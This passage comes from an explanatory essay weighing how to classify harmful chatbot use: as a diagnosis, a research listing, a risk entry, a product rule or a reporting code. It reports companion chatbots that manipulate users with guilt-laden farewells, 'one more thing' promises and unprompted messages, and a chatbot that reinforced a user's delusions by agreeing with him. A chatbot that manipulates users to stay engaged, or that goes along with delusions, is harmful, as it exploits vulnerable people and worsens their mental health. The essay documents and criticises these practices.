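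Allen Frances and the critics who say people are not becoming "AIholic" both oppose a diagnosis now, although Frances thinks chatbot dependence is real and dangerous. Supporters of a diagnosis reasonably argue that it would help people get treatment, since many insurers pay only for recognised disorders. But the evidence does not yet support one, and the WHO's rules make a premature definition unusually damaging.

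### A condition for further study

The American Psychiatric Association listed internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study in DSM-5 in 2013, and it could do the same for compulsive chatbot use. ICD-11 has no such tier, so only the association could take this option. A listing can rest on less evidence than a diagnosis, because its purpose is to get researchers to study the same condition.

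Researchers who study problematic chatbot use need a shared set of proposed criteria. With one, they could at least tell whether two studies had measured the same problem. Vasiliu found at least seven questionnaires for problematic chatbot use, each supported by only a few studies, and they have almost never been compared with one another. One has five questions about reliance on AI, while another has six about addiction symptoms such as tolerance and withdrawal, so a student could easily score high on one and low on the other.

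The first criteria may stick even if they are poor. Vasiliu warns of a tautology, in which researchers borrow symptoms from other addictions, find that chatbot users report them, and conclude that chatbots are addictive. An official list of borrowed symptoms would make this worse. Researchers built questionnaires on the American gaming criteria for years before the Delphi panel rated two of them, tolerance and deception, poorly. A provisional listing also tends to gain authority. Poznyak cited the American listing in support of gaming disorder, although the manual had listed the condition provisionally because its status was uncertain.

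A listing would change little for Leah at first. Her doctor could compare her case with the description, but an insurer that pays only for recognised disorders would have no new reason to pay. The listing would do nothing for Martin unless the association also listed chatbot-related psychosis. That might be the more useful subject, because doctors know much less about whether a chatbot changes the course of psychosis than about how to diagnose it.

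### A risk entry like hazardous gaming

ICD-11 lists hazardous gaming as a health risk, not a disorder, and the WHO could add a matching entry for chatbot use through the same five-yearly update. A doctor could then record a worrying pattern of use without diagnosing a mental illness. This looks like the cautious option, and it would carry less stigma.

A chatbot entry would need studies showing that people who use chatbots in a certain way come to more harm later. Researchers have looked for this link and mostly not found it. Neither the year-long study of Character.AI users nor the one of Chinese adolescents found a direct link on average. Small groups may still be at risk, but little evidence would support a general entry for heavy chatbot use.

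A narrower entry might do better. Frances argues in Psychiatric Times that chatbots can help adults with minor problems but are dangerous for people with severe mental illness, addictions or a vulnerability to conspiracy theories. He also thinks the risk of dependence outweighs the benefit for anyone under 18, though little data supports that judgement. Defining risk by both the person and the use is still a sound idea, and researchers could test it by following people with a history of psychosis or mania.

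A risk entry would have suited Leah in her second month, when she was losing sleep but still passing her exams, though she is now past that stage. It would have missed Martin, because he had no known vulnerability and saw no doctor before the crisis. An early warning is useful only if an intervention follows it. The Lancet Psychiatry Commission's report, by Fineberg and colleagues, mentions one candidate, the BootStRaP project, which is testing an app-supported programme to promote healthier internet habits in children and adolescents.

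If AI harms were classed as a risk factor, most of the effort would fall on users and their parents, since the usual response to a risk factor is advice to cut down. Doctors might also apply the category to any teenager whose parents were worried, as critics feared would happen with gaming.

### A product category

Legislatures and regulators have begun to define AI companions as a kind of product without waiting for a diagnosis. They could also define a category by particular features, such as unprompted messages or farewells that make users feel guilty for leaving. To justify a rule based on such a feature, a regulator would need to show that the feature exists and changes what people do, but not that anyone was ill. The company would have to redesign the product, and an inspector would have to check it.

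De Freitas and colleagues offer a definition of manipulative farewells that a regulator could adapt. A chatbot's reply is manipulative if it appeals to a specific emotion, comes after the user has clearly signalled a wish to leave, and tries to override that wish. An inspector can check the first two criteria in a transcript. The third requires judgement, though this is easy when the reply is "Please don't leave".

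A rule that covered only appeals to guilt would miss the more effective tactic. In the experiment, the promise of "one more thing" kept people chatting longer than an appeal to guilt did. Needy and coercive replies were also the most likely to make people say they would criticise the app to others and see the company as legally liable. Companies therefore have some reason to drop appeals to guilt on their own but keep promising "one more thing", which is the tactic a regulator most needs to cover.

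A rule on farewells would also have limited reach, because most users close the app without saying goodbye. It would protect heavy users most, since more than half of the longest conversations that De Freitas and colleagues checked included a goodbye. But a company that could no longer pressure Leah to stay when she said goodbye could send her a message an hour later. Vasiliu cites research on chatbots that start conversations themselves and notify users by email, a practice that may teach people to expect a reward whenever a notification arrives.

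A rule against unprompted messages would therefore help Leah more than a rule about farewells. It would have to exempt reminders that users set themselves, or it would also stop a chatbot from reminding a patient to take her pills. Even with a good rule, Leah would still have eight months of missed schoolwork and no friends, and she would need help from people.

Neither rule would have helped Martin, because he was not trying to leave, received no unprompted messages, and was not using a companion chatbot. His chatbot harmed him by agreeing with him. A regulator could instead define a category by that behaviour, for example by requiring companies to test whether a chatbot goes along with delusions in long conversations. OpenAI's 40-turn tests for suicide and self-harm suggest that companies can measure this kind of behaviour. Such a rule would also apply to general assistants, but it would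 be harder to defend against free speech objections because it concerns what a chatbot writes.

Supporters of this approach include the Lancet Psychiatry Commission, which wants safer design and restrictions on potentially harmful features. Opponents worry that broad rules amount to a ban. California's governor raised this concern when he vetoed the stricter of two bills on children's chatbots. A narrower rule weakens that objection but is more likely to miss new designs.

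### A reporting category

A reporting category would count cases in which a chatbot seems to have played a part, without naming a new disease. ICD-11's coding system already allows for this. A stem code gives the patient's main condition, and an extension code adds detail, such as its severity or the substance involved. An extension code for chatbot involvement could follow the code for psychosis or depression. The ICD's conventions distinguish "due to", which implies a cause, from "associated with", which does not. With the weaker wording, a doctor could record the chatbot's involvement without deciding whether it caused the condition.

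The WHO could probably add such an extension code faster than a diagnosis, because the five-year wait applies to the main codes and extension codes are free of most of the structural limits on updates. It would need only evidence that doctors see such cases and would use the code. Bergson and colleagues have already supplied some of that evidence, though they had to find their patients by keyword search, whereas a hospital with a code could have produced the list in minutes.

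That Tennessee hospital could not use an ICD-11 code, however, because the United States has not set a date for adopting ICD-11. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 132 countries as "at various stages of implementation", which can include countries that have made very little progress. In the meantime, American authorities could add a similar code to their own edition of the ICD. Legislatures can also require companies to report, as California will from July 2027.

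The most likely error is to mistake coincidence for harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's hospitals admit 1,000 people with a first psychosis in a year, and that 400 of them are ordinary chatbot users. If doctors added the code for every user, they would record 400 cases even if chatbots had not affected anyone's illness, and the number would rise as chatbots became more popular. A useful code would need a stricter condition, such as evidence that the delusion or suicidal plan appeared in the chats and the chatbot went along with it.

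The opposite error is just as likely, because doctors cannot record what they don't ask about. Frances wants them to consider a chatbot's influence whenever symptoms are new or have suddenly got worse. That would have brought out Martin's story on the day he reached hospital. This option covers his case best, though only after the event, and it would not change his treatment much. It would cover Leah's only if she had a main diagnosis, since an extension code cannot stand alone. If her doctor found no depression or anxiety and hesitated to use 6C5Y, her case would not be counted.

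### The options compared

| Option | Who could create it | Who carries the burden | Likeliest error | Does it reach Leah? | Does it reach Martin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | WHO or American Psychiatric Association | Patients and doctors | False labels for heavy users | Probably, if her doctor treats her case as severe | No |
| Condition for further study | American Psychiatric Association | Researchers | Poor criteria that stick | Not directly | No |
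| Risk entry | WHO | Users, parents and doctors | Labels for ordinary teenagers | Yes, but only months ago | No |
| Product category | Legislatures and regulators | Companies and inspectors | Missing the next design | Yes, if it covers unprompted messages | Only if it covers agreement with delusions |
| Reporting category | WHO, health ministries or legislatures | Doctors and companies | Counting coincidences as harm | Only alongside another diagnosis | Yes, after the event |

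### Whose problem is it?

One objection to any diagnosis is that it blames the patient for a problem the industry created. On this view, a doctor who tells Leah that she has a disorder is treating the fault as hers, while the app that messages her at midnight stays the same. The Lancet Psychiatry Commission gives this objection some support, as Fineberg and colleagues conclude that individual vulnerability and poor self-control cannot explain problematic internet use on their own, because design can reinforce it.

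Frances blames companies more bluntly, writing in Psychiatric Times that maximising engagement is the highest priority in programming chatbots and comparing free access to a drug pusher's free samples. He proposes publicity, class actions and protections for children, such as minimum ages and parental controls. His claim about priorities fairly describes some companion apps, but it is too sweeping for general assistants, whose makers lose money on long chats with flat-fee subscribers.

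The usual reply is that without a diagnosis people go untreated and uncounted. The treatment argument is weaker than it sounds, since none of the six countries in the WHO comparison described new insurance coverage from the gaming diagnosis, and Leah can already get help if she is depressed or anxious. The reply is strongest for people whose only problem is the chatbot, and nobody knows how many there are.

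Leaving AI harms uncounted would be a real loss, because governments tend to fund what they can measure. But an extension code or a duty on companies to report harms would allow them to be counted without diagnosing anyone with a new illness.

A diagnosis doesn't free an industry from responsibility, which weakens the objection. Games publishers lobbied hard against gaming disorder, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had expected it to shift the blame onto players. Gambling disorder has been a diagnosis for decades, and governments still regulate casinos through licensing. Kaley's case suggested that company lawyers can use either a missing diagnosis or a strict one to their advantage in court.

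A diagnosis can draw attention and money towards clinics and away from design, although nobody has measured whether the gaming diagnosis has done so. The American manual, the DSM, may offer a partial remedy. Under the roadmap in the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), clinicians would record a patient's circumstances alongside the diagnosis, including social, cultural and environmental influences on health. An app that keeps prompting a 15-year-old to return could plausibly count as one of these influences, in which case her notes would describe the app's role as well as her condition.
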